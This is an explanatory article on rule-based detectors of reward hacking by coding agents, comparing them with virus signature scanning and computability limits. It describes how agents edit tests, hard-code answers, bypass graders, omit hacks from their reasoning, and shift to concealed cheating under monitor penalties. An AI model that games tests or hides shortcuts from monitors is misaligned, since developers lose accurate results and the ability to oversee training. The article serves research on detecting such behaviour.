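# Pattern-matching detectors of coding-agent shortcuts, and what signature-based malware detection predicts for them

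## What pattern detectors look for and what counts as a shortcut

A coding agent is a language model that edits files, runs commands and checks its own work until it finishes a programming task. Developers usually judge the result by running tests, and during training the test result often becomes the agent's reward. An agent can earn that reward by writing code that does what the task was meant to require, or by taking a shortcut, which is any other way to get a passing result. Researchers call such shortcuts reward hacking. Many developers search for them with rules that match the text or structure of the code, much as virus scanners match known patterns in files.

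Suppose a developer asks an agent to repair a function that should return the median of a list of numbers. The test file, which the agent can read, checks two lists. The agent leaves the bug in place and adds two `if` statements that return the expected medians for those lists, so both tests pass. The developer's text rule catches this edit because it flags any `if` statement that compares the input with a value from the test file. On another run, the agent stores the same two answers in a different form, without such a comparison. The rule misses this edit, although the function still fails on any third list.

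The developer's rule is a pattern detector, also called a syntactic detector, because it judges code by its text or structure without running it. A behavioural detector judges a program by what it does when run or by the results it produces. Trying a third list is a simple example of behavioural detection.

### Families of shortcut, and the disputed cases

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, describe reward hacking as exploiting a flaw in the training environment to get high reward without doing the intended task. In coding, most recorded cases fall into four types. An agent can edit the tests, deleting or weakening the ones it fails. It can hard-code outputs, so that the program prints the expected answers without computing them. It can special-case inputs, as in the median example, by writing separate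 code for the values used in the tests. Or it can bypass the grader. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, studied three kinds of bypass: ending the test run early with a success status, returning objects that count as equal to anything, and adding configuration that reports failures as passes.

Which family of shortcut appears depends heavily on what the environment allows. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 173,561 coding runs from a small model, using prompts that invited shortcuts, and had a stronger model sort them. Where the agent could edit the tests, the stronger model found 13,216 cases of test tampering and only 265 cases from the other three families combined. It found 11,937 hard-coded solutions and 8,850 special-cased ones where the test file was read-only. Rules written for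 the editable setting would have matched little in the read-only one. Agents with network access and a full repository can also fetch the official fix from the internet or from later versions left in the repository's history, which Kim, Shi and colleagues (2026) count as shortcuts in *FrogNano*, a Microsoft Research report on a small coding agent.

Researchers differ on what counts as a shortcut. In *EVILGENIE*, a benchmark of programming puzzles that gives the agent access to the test files, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) treated hard-coding and test editing as reward hacking but put heuristic solutions in a separate category. A heuristic solution might work properly on small inputs and print 0 for every large one, because 0 is usually right. Of Claude Code's answers to 145 well-posed problems, 2.1% hard-coded test cases and 20.7% were heuristic. Counting heuristic solutions as shortcuts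 too would make the rate about eleven times as high.

Researchers also disagree about whether a failed attempt counts as a shortcut. An agent that deletes one failing test and then fails another has gained nothing, but Jiang and colleagues still label the run a shortcut because training should discourage the attempt. Kim and colleagues record separately whether a behaviour was present and whether it could have changed the reward. Hu and colleagues count a submission only if a pattern rule finds a known mechanism in it, the ordinary grader passes it and a stricter grader fails it. Shortcut rates from these works therefore measure different things and aren't directly comparable.

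Some exclusions are less controversial. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) does not count reading the test files as hacking if the agent doesn't edit them. The rubric in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) excludes memoization (storing earlier results to save time) and code that is merely wrong.

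Even with a careful rubric, wrong code and gamed code can look identical. *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a patch that was supposed to count conflicting records but always reported 1. It passed because the benchmark's test contained exactly one conflict. The task description included the phrase "one failure", which an honest reader could have misunderstood, and Yao and colleagues make no claim about intent.

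### Signatures, and the layers a detector can inspect

Virus scanning supplied much of the vocabulary for this kind of rule. A signature is a stored pattern, such as a byte string, hash or rule, whose presence marks a file as malicious. TechTarget's *virus signature (virus definition)* likens it to a fingerprint, which may belong to a single virus or a whole family. The strictest kind is a hash of the entire file, a short number that changes when any byte changes. Looser signatures describe fragments of a file. YARA, a tool that Victor Alvarez of the scanning service VirusTotal released in 2013, lets an analyst list several strings and set a logical condition, such as requiring any two to appear, so that one rule covers many variants. Malware writers have responded with techniques such as polymorphic code, which changes its encrypted wrapping from copy to copy but behaves the same way.

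Rules for shortcuts apply the same idea to source code. One check in *TestJack* compares the numbers and strings in an agent's patch with those in the tests. A long checksum that appears in both is suspicious, but a shared 0 or standard error message usually isn't. A rule strict enough to catch the patch that always reported 1 would also flag a lot of legitimate code.

Matching text takes very little compute. A word-frequency classifier that Jiang and colleagues tested needed 0.75 milliseconds per attempt on one processor thread. Its weakness is that it depends on wording, as in the median example. Using a syntax tree, the grammatical structure that a compiler extracts from code, removes some of this weakness because the tree leaves out spacing and comments. Comparing two trees can also show that an agent removed a test case. The tree-based classifier in the same study took 0.41 milliseconds,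 but it measured changes to the test file. It did no better than guessing in the read-only setting, where there were no such changes.

Matching patterns in a submission's text or syntax tree can't show that the suspicious code caused it to pass. As Hu and colleagues point out, the code may never run, may not affect the grader, or may sit beside a correct solution. They therefore run each submission through two graders. The ordinary grader runs inside a test framework that also loads the agent's files, which makes the three bypasses possible. The strict grader calls the function directly in a separate process and compares the outputs as text. A submission that passes the ordinary grader and fails the strict one has probably exploited the difference, but the strict grader can also reject code for unrelated reasons, which is why they use the combined criterion. This method requires a second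 test environment and an extra run per submission. Because the strict grader uses the same test inputs, hard-coded answers can pass it too, and these made up most of the strict passes for two of the four models.

Held-out tests, which the agent never sees, target that blind spot. Gabor and colleagues withheld 30% of the test cases for each problem, up to ten. A program that only hard-codes answers to the visible cases will probably fail the hidden ones. So will a genuine attempt that is too slow or misses an edge case. Three of Claude Code's heuristic solutions, however, passed every visible and hidden test. Yao and colleagues write new tests for each solution and keep only those that a known correct solution passes. Of 4,487 passing runs on five benchmarks, 34.4% violated some requirement of the task, a figure that includes honest oversights as well as shortcuts. Each audit requires a correct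 solution to check against and a separate, long agent session with repeated builds.

A monitor (any system that inspects an agent's code, actions, reasoning or internal states for shortcuts) can also read what the agent writes while it works. The monitor is usually an LLM judge, a language model that receives the material with a rubric and returns a verdict. This takes an extra model call for every attempt, and the agent may not mention the shortcut in its written reasoning. In the training runs of Hu and colleagues, two models omitted or excused the hack in their reasoning in about 30% of confirmed cases, and the other two did so in nearly all cases. A transcript without other evidence can also be a poor basis for judgement. In a small test of 40 runs in *BenchShield* (2026), a language model given only the task, the transcript and the outcome missed 65% of the hacks and flagged 62.5% of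 the honest runs.

The last layer a detector can examine is the model's internal states, the numbers it computes on the way to each word. A probe is a small classifier that reads them. Jiang and colleagues' probes reused states the agent had already computed, so they added about 3 milliseconds and no extra text. But a probe needs labelled examples and access to the model's internals, which customers of commercial models normally lack. It can also miss families of shortcuts absent from its examples. Probes trained without examples of test tampering were noticeably worse at recognising it.

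### Logging, screening and penalties

Most shortcuts of interest arise in or after reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and score. The model makes several attempts at a task, a grader gives each a number, and the training procedure adjusts the model so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely. In the common group-relative version, which Kim and colleagues use with eight attempts per task, the size and direction of the adjustment depend on an attempt's advantage:

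advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

If seven of eight attempts at a hard task are honest and fail, for a reward of 0, and one takes a shortcut and passes, for a reward of 1, the average reward is 0.125. The shortcut's advantage is then about +2.6 and each honest attempt's is about −0.4, so training makes the shortcut more likely.

A developer with a detector can respond in three ways. With logging only, the developer stores the flag for people to read and leaves the reward unchanged. With screening, the developer drops flagged attempts from training. In the example, this leaves seven equal zeros, so the model learns nothing from the group. With a penalty, the developer reduces the reward when the monitor flags an attempt. A penalty of 1 lowers the shortcut's reward to 0, the same as the honest failures, while a penalty of 2 lowers it to −1 and makes its advantage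 about −2.6. Jiang and colleagues write the general form as R − λψ, where R is 1 for a visible pass and 0 otherwise, ψ is the monitor's score between 0 and 1, and λ sets the weight of that score.

Replacing one of the honest failures with a second shortcut, worded so that the detector does not flag it, shows how each approach puts pressure on the agent. Under logging, the flagged and unflagged versions both earn a reward of 1 and get the same advantage, so the detector itself gives the agent no reason to change its wording. (A developer who uses the logs to choose between model versions does apply some pressure, but more slowly.) Under screening, the unflagged version is the only pass left in the group and gets an advantage of about +2.4. With a penalty of 2, it gets +2 and the flagged version gets −2. Screening and penalties both favour shortcuts the detector misses, but only the penalty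 pushes the agent away from those it catches.

Wong and colleagues rank the options by how much signal about the monitor reaches the agent. A penalty proportional to the monitor's score gives the most, a fixed penalty above a threshold gives less, and screening gives the least. But hacking can still grow when the signal is low. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Steering RL Training*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025) found that hacking rose to 0.9% under screening even with a perfectly accurate monitor, apparently because related attempts that fell short of a full hack stayed in the training data.

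### False alarms, misses and base rates

A false positive is a flag on honest work, and a false negative is a shortcut the detector misses. Most detectors produce a score, and the developer picks the threshold above which work is flagged. Lowering the threshold reduces false negatives but increases false positives.

AUC summarises the ranking without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that the detector scores a random shortcut above a random honest attempt, with ties counting half; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If two shortcuts score 0.9 and 0.4 and three honest attempts score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, five of the six pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.83. Jiang and colleagues compute AUC separately for each programming problem and then average, so a detector can't raise its AUC by recognising which problems are easy to exploit.

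The share of a detector's flags that are correct depends on how common shortcuts are, which AUC does not reflect. If 1% of 10,000 attempts are shortcuts, a detector that catches 95% of shortcuts and wrongly flags 5% of honest attempts will flag 95 of the 100 shortcuts and 495 of the 9,900 honest attempts. Only 95 of the 590 flags, about 16%, are correct. Catching every shortcut would raise that share only to about 17%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% instead would raise it to about 90%.

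Axelsson (1999) made this argument about break-ins to computer networks in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. If a site logs a million records a day, including two intrusions of ten records each, a detector that catches every intrusion record and raises one false alarm per 100,000 records is still wrong in a third of its alarms. Axelsson also warned that making a pattern more general, to catch more variations, raises the risk of false alarms. The obvious repair to the median rule carries this risk because it makes the pattern more general.

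A shortcut rate of 1% is realistic in some settings. Jiang and colleagues found shortcuts in 0.9% of 4,000 runs with read-only tests and a neutral prompt. When the agent could rewrite the tests, the rate was 19.5%, even without the instruction to succeed "by any means necessary". At that rate, 82% of the same imaginary detector's flags would be correct. Kim and colleagues ran deliberately broad rules over 2,499 runs, and a second-stage LLM judge confirmed 31 of the 546 flags, or 5.7%. The rules had flagged agents for fetching data linked in a bug report and for adding ordinary regression tests.

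All of these rates come from attempts that had already been collected and labelled. Malware authors can rewrite a file once a scanner can detect it. An agent in training changes with every update, and if training penalises the shortcuts a detector flags, the agent changes partly in response to the detector. It is an open question whether a detector's performance on known cases predicts its performance after malware authors or agents adapt to it.

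## Theory: what a pattern cannot decide and when hiding pays

Two areas of theory help explain how well a detector can work once its targets adapt. Computability theory, which studies what questions a program can answer, rules out a perfect detector even with unlimited time. For imperfect detectors, a recent model of incentives shows when penalising the shortcuts they catch will make an agent honest and when it will favour shortcuts they miss.

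### Cohen's contradictory virus

Cohen defined a virus as a program that infects other programs by modifying them to include a possibly altered copy of itself. *Cure of Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1984) gave a short proof that no program can separate viruses from all other programs without error. *Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987) later published the theory in a journal, together with several experiments.

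Suppose a detector, D, always finishes and correctly answers whether any given program is a virus. An attacker can then write a program that contains D and runs it on the program's own code. If D answers "virus", the program infects nothing, so it isn't a virus and D is wrong. If D answers "not a virus", the program infects other files, and D is wrong again. So no perfect detector can exist. This makes virus detection undecidable, which means that no program can answer the yes-or-no question correctly in every case.

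Cohen used the same argument to show that no program can correctly decide, for every pair of virus variants, whether they are equivalent. Ideally, a scanner with one copy of a virus would do this to recognise every rewritten copy. Two variants can each contain the supposed equivalence checker and run it on the pair. If the checker classifies them as equivalent, one prints 1 and the other prints 0, so they differ. If it classifies them as different, neither prints anything and they behave identically.

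Detecting a virus by its behaviour is also undecidable. A compiler that compiles a new version of itself is a virus under Cohen's definition, but it infects other programs only when given certain inputs. Watching it run on other inputs doesn't show what it will do on those. Predicting which inputs trigger infection would require recognising a virus by its appearance, which Cohen had already shown to be undecidable.

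### From viruses to the median function

Henry Gordon Rice had already proved a more general theorem in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. It applies to semantic properties, which concern a program's behaviour (does it finish on every input?), but not to syntactic properties, which concern its text (does it contain an `if` statement?). He proved that every semantic property is undecidable unless all programs have it or none do.

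Whether a function returns the median of every list is a semantic property, and no checker can decide it for every function. Suppose one could. Take any program Q and write a function that runs Q, ignores its output, and then computes the median correctly. This function returns the median of every list if Q stops, and never returns anything if Q runs forever. The checker's verdict would therefore reveal whether Q stops, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this for every Q.

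If the function in the median example gives a wrong answer on a third list, the developer knows it isn't general, but right answers on a thousand lists prove only that it handles those thousand. Real tasks usually limit the input size and the running time, so the developer could in principle decide the question by trying every permitted input. In practice there are usually too many to try. For example, there are 2^6400 different lists of one hundred 64-bit integers.

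Even a complete record of a function's outputs wouldn't settle whether the function is a shortcut. For example, a function might store delivery prices for three postcodes and return an error for any other. This is a complete solution if the task was to look up prices for the only three postcodes a shop serves, but a shortcut if the task was to calculate a price for any postcode from its distance to the warehouse and the tests happen to use those three. A detector that sees only the code must give the same verdict in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them. This limit comes from not knowing the task, not from computability. Giving the detector the task description helps only as far as the description records what the developer wanted, which can be ambiguous, as the "one failure" patch in *TestJack* shows.

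### One virus at a time

Cohen's proof concerns a single detector for all viruses, but antivirus companies have the easier task of writing a separate check for each virus they know. In *An Undetectable Computer Virus* (2000), IBM researchers David Chess and Steve White showed that some viruses can't be detected perfectly even by a check written just for them. Their virus changes its code as it spreads, and for any detector, one of its possible variants contains that detector. That variant runs the detector on itself and spreads only if the detector reports it clean, so either answer is wrong. Cohen's argument requires a new virus for each detector, while a single virus is enough for Chess and White's. 3OHA's *Two impossibility results in computer virology* (2024) ranks both findings among the most important in the classic theory of viruses.

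Both proofs allow the detector unlimited time and let the virus carry a detector of any size. *Reliable Identification of Bounded-Length Viruses Is NP-Complete* (Spinellis, 2003) considers a known virus of bounded length in a known environment. Finding a fixed string takes at most as many steps as the combined lengths of the string and the file, but the paper proves that reliably identifying a virus that rewrites itself is NP-complete. NP-complete problems are the hardest of the problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. A quick method for solving any one of them would yield a quick method for all, but nobody knows whether such a method exists.

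Spinellis based the proof on satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether any choice of true and false for a formula's variables makes the formula true. The virus carries a formula, a counter and a marker that starts as false. Each time it reproduces, it uses the counter's binary digits as truth values for the variables. If they make the formula true, the new copy's marker becomes true and stays true in every later copy. The virus then adds one to the counter. With the formula "(x0 or x1) and not x0", the first two attempts fail and the third, with x0 false and x1 true, succeeds. With N variables, the virus has tried every combination after 2^N generations. A detector that could reliably tell whether a copy with a true marker can descend from the original would therefore solve satisfiability.

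NP-completeness alone doesn't imply that such a detector needs exponential time, in which every extra variable multiplies the work by at least some fixed factor. That conclusion usually relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT, a restricted form of satisfiability, needs exponential time. OpenAI refuted it in October 2026, and Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) contains an independent refutation. OpenAI's algorithm, described in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), has a running time that grows more slowly than any exponential but faster than any fixed power of the input's length. It is still unknown whether a quick method exists.

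The refutation does not help virus scanners in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to trying every combination on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

### Why imperfect detectors can still work

All of these proofs concern detectors that never make a mistake. Spinellis also described a "good-enough" detector for the puzzle-carrying virus. It flags any file that contains the virus's reproducing code, whatever the values of the counter and marker, and its running time grows only in proportion to the file's length. It raises some false alarms because it also flags combinations of counter and marker that the virus could never produce. Users would probably tolerate this, since innocent programs rarely contain that code. Cohen also suggested accepting false alarms and some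 misses to catch a large number of viruses. Evans (2017) likewise concluded in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* that the impossibility of perfect detection does not make detection hopeless.

The trade-off between false alarms and misses may be worse for shortcuts than for viruses, because legitimate code resembles shortcuts more often. The broad rules that Kim and colleagues tried raised mostly false alarms. Spinellis worried that viruses that rewrite themselves heavily might eventually leave scanners with a similar choice between many false alarms and many misses.

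Perfect detection is also possible when what is being inspected is simple enough. Cohen (1984) listed systems "without general interpretation of information" among the few where protection against viruses is possible. In such a system, data can't act as an arbitrary program. Some checks on coding agents stay within similar limits. A byte-by-byte comparison with a saved copy determines exactly whether an agent changed a test file. If a task asks for a basic regular expression (a pattern that describes a set of strings), a program can decide whether the agent's pattern accepts exactly the same strings as a reference solution.

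None of these results gives an error rate. The theorems do not distinguish a detector that fails only on one contrived program from one that misses half of all shortcuts. The error rate depends on which programs the detector is run on. Cohen noted that a specific check can catch any particular virus, and that an attacker who knows the check can alter the virus to pass it. If both sides kept changing, Cohen expected harder-to-detect viruses to survive more often, but thought the eventual balance was unclear in all but the simplest cases.

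### When a penalty makes hiding pay

*Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) applies the same evolutionary reasoning to AI training. It treats a penalty as a form of selection, because training makes better-rewarded behaviours more common. Its model compares overt cheating with concealed cheating, which is any cheating that the monitor detects less often, whether or not the agent meant to hide it. For example, if a monitor catches test editing more often than hard-coded answers, an agent that switches from editing tests to hard-coding answers has concealed its cheating in this sense.

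On each task the agent works honestly, cheats overtly, cheats in a concealed way, or reports that the task can't be solved. A completed task earns a reward of 1, and all deductions are fractions of that reward. The agent assigns probability w to the task being unsolvable. Honest work on a solvable task reduces the agent's payoff by e. On an unsolvable task, an honest agent gives up, for a payoff of 0. Any attempt to cheat reduces the payoff by k, and concealing it reduces the payoff by a further c. The monitor detects overt cheating with probability d_O and concealed cheating with the lower probability d_K. In the version that rewards reports, a report earns r, but the developer checks a share σ of reports and gives no reward for those that turn out to be false.

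The expected payoff of each action is then as follows.

| Developer's policy | Honest work | Overt cheating | Concealed cheating | Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | (1 − w)(1 − e) | 1 − k | 1 − c − k | 0 |
| Penalty | (1 − w)(1 − e) | 1 − d_O − k | 1 − d_K − c − k | 0 |
| No reward for cheating | (1 − w)(1 − e) | −k | −c − k | 0 |
| Penalty and paid reports | (1 − w)(1 − e) | 1 − d_O − k | 1 − d_K − c − k | r[1 − σ(1 − w)] |

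Without a penalty, concealment is a waste of effort, because overt cheating earns the same reward and costs c less. The penalty withholds the reward from cheating that the monitor detects. Subtracting the two cheating payoffs in the penalty row shows that concealed cheating now pays more than overt cheating when

d_O − d_K > c.

That is, hiding wins when the detection it avoids is worth more than it costs. Cheating might still pay less than giving up, which earns 0. When the first condition holds, the penalty removes cheating from unsolvable tasks only if the payoff of concealed cheating is negative, which means

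d_K > 1 − c − k.

If cheating and hiding are both cheap, the monitor has to catch nearly all concealed cheating to meet this condition.

On tasks that might be solvable, honest work competes as well. Setting its payoff equal to that of concealed cheating gives the threshold belief

w1 = 1 − (1 − d_K − c − k) ÷ (1 − e).

When concealed cheating has a positive payoff that is higher than the payoff of overt cheating, the agent does best to work honestly below w1 and to cheat and conceal it above w1.

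As an invented example, let d_O = 0.9, d_K = 0.3, c = k = 0.05 and e = 0.3. Before the penalty, overt cheating yields 0.95, concealed cheating 0.90 and honest work at most 0.70, so the agent cheats overtly on every task. After the penalty, overt cheating yields 0.05 and concealed cheating 0.60. The agent then hides a shortcut if it thinks the chance that a task is unsolvable is above the threshold of 1 − 0.60 ÷ 0.70, or about 0.14. If it puts that chance at 5%, it expects 0.665 from honest work and works honestly, but at 30% it expects only 0.49 and hides a shortcut.

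Even if the developer refines the existing rules until they catch all overt cheating (d_O = 1), concealed cheating still yields a payoff of 0.60. Only a higher detection rate for concealed cheating, d_K, lowers that figure, and d_K would have to exceed 0.90 before concealment stopped being worthwhile on hopeless tasks. Seven monitors that each caught 30% of concealed cheating independently would together catch about 92%, which is enough. But if all the monitors share a blind spot that covers more than a tenth of concealed cheating, as a set of text rules easily could, adding more of the same kind can never be enough.

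How often the agent conceals also depends on how well it can tell which tasks are unsolvable. Suppose 20% of them are. If the agent always knows which, it conceals only on those. If it can't tell them apart, it gives every task a 20% chance of being unsolvable, which is above the threshold, so it conceals on all of them. A figure of that size is plausible for hard benchmarks. Hochberg cites ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark in which 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, though some of those may be solvable.

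Training takes time to reach the behaviour that earns the most reward. In Hochberg's equations, an action spreads while it earns more than the average reward, but a rare action spreads slowly at first. A penalty can therefore seem to succeed at first. In simulations where 30% of tasks were unsolvable and nothing indicated which ones, the agent became honest almost everywhere before concealed cheating took over. In a small simulated network, concealed cheating took over after a median of 250 updates when it began at 1% of attempts and 18,450 when it began at 0.1%. In 7 of the 20 runs at the lower rate, it hadn't taken over after 20,000 updates, so a real training run might end before it does.

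### A fine larger than the reward

So far the penalty has only cancelled the reward, like the penalty of 1 in the earlier example of eight attempts. The developer can also add a fine, φ, which makes the reward for a flagged attempt negative. Each action's expected reward then falls by φ times its chance of being flagged.

With the invented numbers and a fine of 1, overt cheating yields −0.85 and concealed cheating 0.30, so the advantage of concealment grows from 0.55 to 1.15. But concealed cheating also yields less than before, so honest work is now the best choice as long as the agent puts the chance that the task is hopeless at 57% or less. If the agent is sure the task is hopeless, it still cheats and hides it, because that yields 0.30 and honest work yields nothing.

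The fine has to exceed 2 to make giving up the better choice there. False alarms raise the requirement, because an agent that gives up honestly will sometimes pay the fine too. If f is the share of honest attempts that the monitor flags, the fine must satisfy

φ > (1 − d_K − c − k) ÷ (d_K − f).

With f = 0.05 the minimum fine rises to 2.4. A fine of that size, together with the rewards lost to false alarms, would cut the payoff of honest work on a solvable task from 0.70 to 0.53. If the monitor flags concealed cheating no more often than honest work, no fine is large enough. In Hochberg's own illustration, where the monitor catches 10% of concealed cheating, the fine has to exceed 8.7 times the reward, or 17.4 times with 5% false alarms. The developer also can't calculate the right fine from the monitor's flags, because the flags don't show how much concealed cheating the monitor misses.

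### Removing the reward or paying for honest reports

The model's second remedy removes the reward for cheating whether or not a monitor notices it, for instance by repairing the flaw that made the shortcut work. In the invented example, overt cheating then yields −0.05 and concealed cheating −0.10. Honest work always yields at least 0, so it beats both at every belief. The developer doesn't need to know d_K, but the repair must cover every shortcut that earns a reward. Developers mostly repair the flaws that their monitors reveal, so shortcuts that the monitors miss may still earn a reward.

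The third remedy keeps the penalty and rewards the agent for reporting that a task can't be solved. OpenAI says it is similarly expanding its graders to reward a model for correctly identifying a broken task. In the theoretical model, the reward r must exceed what concealed cheating earns, here 0.60, or the agent will hide a shortcut even on a task it knows it can't solve.

Setting r to 1 meets that threshold but creates a problem with false reports. If the developer checks 20% of reports, falsely calling a solvable task unsolvable earns an average reward of 0.80, while honest work earns 0.70, so the agent reports every task. If the developer checks 80%, the agent does better by reporting than by hiding a shortcut only when it thinks a task is more than 50% likely to be unsolvable, and it still hides shortcuts between 14% and 50%. If the developer checks about 47%, the agent hides no shortcuts.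 It works honestly below 14% and reports above it, although some of the tasks it reports would have been solvable. As with the fine, the developer needs to know d_K to find the right share of reports to check.

It also matters whether the payment for reporting is introduced before the penalty or together with it. In Hochberg's simulations of a single network that handled all tasks, when the two arrived together, the network was still concealing after 8,000 updates in 50 of 100 runs, and in all 50 runs that used Adam, a widely used training algorithm. Hochberg suggests that training on solvable tasks, where a report is false and pays less than honest work, made the network less likely to report on any task. When the payment was in place before the penalty, 98 of 100 runs ended in reporting.

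### The divergence test

A fall in the training monitor's flags is what a developer would see whether cheating had stopped or had become harder to detect. Hochberg proposes a second monitor to tell the two apart. The developer uses it neither to train the model nor to choose between versions. In the simplest case it detects overt cheating as often as the training monitor does, catches concealed cheating with a higher probability, d′_K, and, like the training monitor, never flags honest work. The expected difference between the shares of attempts that the two monitors flag is

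(d′_K − d_K) × κ,

where κ is the share of attempts with concealed cheating. If cheating has stopped, κ is 0 and so is the difference.

Suppose that in the invented example 20% of tasks are unsolvable, the agent knows which ones, and the second monitor catches 70% of concealed cheating. Before the penalty, the agent cheats overtly on every task and both monitors flag 90% of attempts. Once concealed cheating has spread on the unsolvable tasks, the training monitor flags 6% of all attempts and the second monitor flags 14%. Hochberg's formula implies that the developer would need to run both monitors on about 110 attempts to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between these rates. If concealed cheating occurred in only 2% of attempts, the developer would need about 1,100.

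The test works only if the second monitor can catch shortcuts that the first one misses. A second set of text rules may miss the same rewritten shortcuts, and then the two monitors would agree while the cheating continues. Held-out tests would complement text rules better because they rely on different evidence. But they also fail code that contains honest mistakes, and a difference in false alarms can produce a gap between the monitors even when no agent cheated, so the developer has to measure both monitors' error rates first. Even a real gap doesn't prove that the penalty caused the concealment.

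An agent can also defeat a test by recognising it. Hochberg gives a precedent from artificial life. Charles Ofria ran a population of self-copying programs and used a separate test environment to find and eliminate any that copied themselves faster than their parents. The programs evolved to recognise the test environment and stop copying there.

### What the model assumes

Hochberg's conditions follow from the payoffs, but the payoffs are assumptions. The costs e, k and c matter to the agent only if the training objective includes them. If a developer rewards only passing tests, effort doesn't reduce the agent's payoff. The main conclusion still holds when all three costs are zero. Honest work then yields 1 − w and concealed cheating yields 1 − d_K, so the agent does best by hiding its cheating whenever it thinks the task is more likely to be unsolvable than the monitor is to catch it. In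 the invented example, setting the costs to zero raises the threshold from 14% to 30%.

Other assumptions are harder to set aside. In the model, honest work on a solvable task always succeeds, whereas real agents often try and fail. The detection probabilities stay fixed, but an agent in training may find new shortcuts that the monitor catches even less often. The basic equations also treat tasks at each level of belief separately, as if learning on one had no effect on another. In the report's simulations, the results can change a lot when a single network handles them all.

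Hochberg writes that the model's application to language-model training is untested. Nine published experiments broadly fit its first two conditions, but none measured the costs and detection probabilities in those conditions or tested the threshold belief. Hochberg's reanalysis of 266 published training runs doesn't test them either. A direct test would have to estimate the agent's own belief about its chance of succeeding honestly on each task, then check whether concealed shortcuts begin where w1 predicts.

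## The record of virus scanners since the 1980s

Since the 1980s, virus writers have had to decide whether hiding is worth the effort, much like the agent in Hochberg's model. Scanners recognised a virus by a feature that stayed the same from copy to copy. Some writers went to the trouble of making that feature vary, and antivirus companies then had to find another that didn't. Nachenberg, who worked at the antivirus company Symantec, described the early stages of this contest in *Computer Virus-Antivirus Coevolution* (1997).

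### Fixed strings and encrypted viruses

The first viruses that infected program files attached identical copies of themselves to one program after another. An analyst who received a new virus looked for a sequence of instructions that appeared in every infection and nowhere else, then added it to the scanner as a signature. The scanner searched each program file for every signature. This worked well while viruses were few, but searching whole files for even a few hundred signatures was very slow on early personal computers, and by November 1996 there were more than 10,000 viruses for the DOS operating system alone.

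Antivirus companies made scanning faster by relying on virus writers' habits. Almost all viruses were smaller than 4 kilobytes, and most sat at the beginning or end of the infected file, so a scanner could find the vast majority by reading less than 8 kilobytes of each program. Almost all also took control at the program's entry point, the first instruction the computer runs, so later scanners followed the instructions from there and searched only the places they led to.

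Some writers responded by encrypting their viruses. An encrypted virus keeps its body scrambled and carries a short routine that unscrambles it when the infected program runs. Most of these viruses used a different key for each copy. Nachenberg illustrates this with a letter shift, which turns VIRUS into WJSVT with a key of one and XKTWU with a key of two. A scanner looking for VIRUS finds neither copy, but both still need an instruction to shift the letters back.

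Scanners therefore began to look for the decryption routine. This made them somewhat less accurate, because the routines were short, and a short signature is more likely to match a harmless program or the wrong virus. To compensate, companies added a second check. When a scanner found a suspicious routine, it tried a few simple ways to decrypt the code and inspect the result. This often worked because most encrypted viruses used weak encryption.

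### Polymorphic code and the emulator

Virus writers next began to vary the decryption routine. Oligomorphic viruses carried a small set of routines and chose one for each copy, so a scanner could still detect them with one signature per routine. Polymorphic viruses generated a new routine for each copy. The mutation engine that did this was usually far more complex than the virus itself, and writers often spent weeks or months on an elaborate one. The best engines could produce far more routines than any list of signatures could hold.

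Antivirus companies first wrote a separate detection program for each engine to recognise the kind of code that engine produced. A trained researcher had to do a thorough analysis for each program, and many of the programs slowed the scanner down. They also raised false alarms, because the engines' code took so many forms that some were hard to tell from legitimate code. Axelsson's warning about making patterns more general applied here too.

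By the mid-1990s several companies had a better method, generic decryption. The scanner ran a suspect program in an emulator, a simulated computer where it could do no damage, and regularly searched the simulated memory for signatures. A polymorphic virus has to decrypt itself before it can spread, so running it exposed the body that its engine had left unchanged. Running the program made the method partly behavioural, but the final decision still depended on a signature. According to Nachenberg, researchers could now add detection for a new polymorphic virus in minutes or hours instead of days or months. A virus writer's weeks of work on an engine therefore delayed detection for much less time.

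Emulation took time, most of it spent on clean files. If the emulator stopped after 15 instructions, it could miss a virus that did something harmless first. If it ran every program for five minutes, it would catch almost all polymorphic viruses, but the scanner would be too slow for ordinary users. No rule can find the right stopping point for every program, for the reasons Turing gave. Nachenberg also warned that some viruses might not run properly on an emulator built for one processor, and that emulating each file for about 20 processor types would make the product unusable.

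### Metamorphic code and less exact methods

Generic decryption works only if the decrypted body is the same in every copy. Metamorphic viruses rewrite all their own code in each copy while keeping its behaviour, so decryption reveals nothing constant. They are harder to write, because their rewriting engine has to be able to alter any part of the program, including itself, without breaking it.

Antivirus companies responded with less exact methods. Heuristics are rules that look for suspicious features, such as an entry point in an unusual place, without requiring a match to a known virus. Cloud reputation uses a file's history. The scanner sends a hash of the file to the antivirus company, which checks how many other computers have the file and how long it has been around. Constant rewriting then hurts the attacker, because a file that exists on only one computer has no history. A new release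 from a small software company has no history either, so the method can raise false alarms.

Machine-learned classifiers learn which combinations of features are suspicious from large collections of labelled files. In *EMBER2024*, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) trained one on up to 2,568 numbers per file, describing features such as its headers, text strings and byte frequencies. The classifier never runs the file, so it is still a pattern detector, but an attacker can't defeat it just by changing one known string. The roughly 70 antivirus products on the scanning service VirusTotal use a mixture of signatures, heuristics and machine learning.

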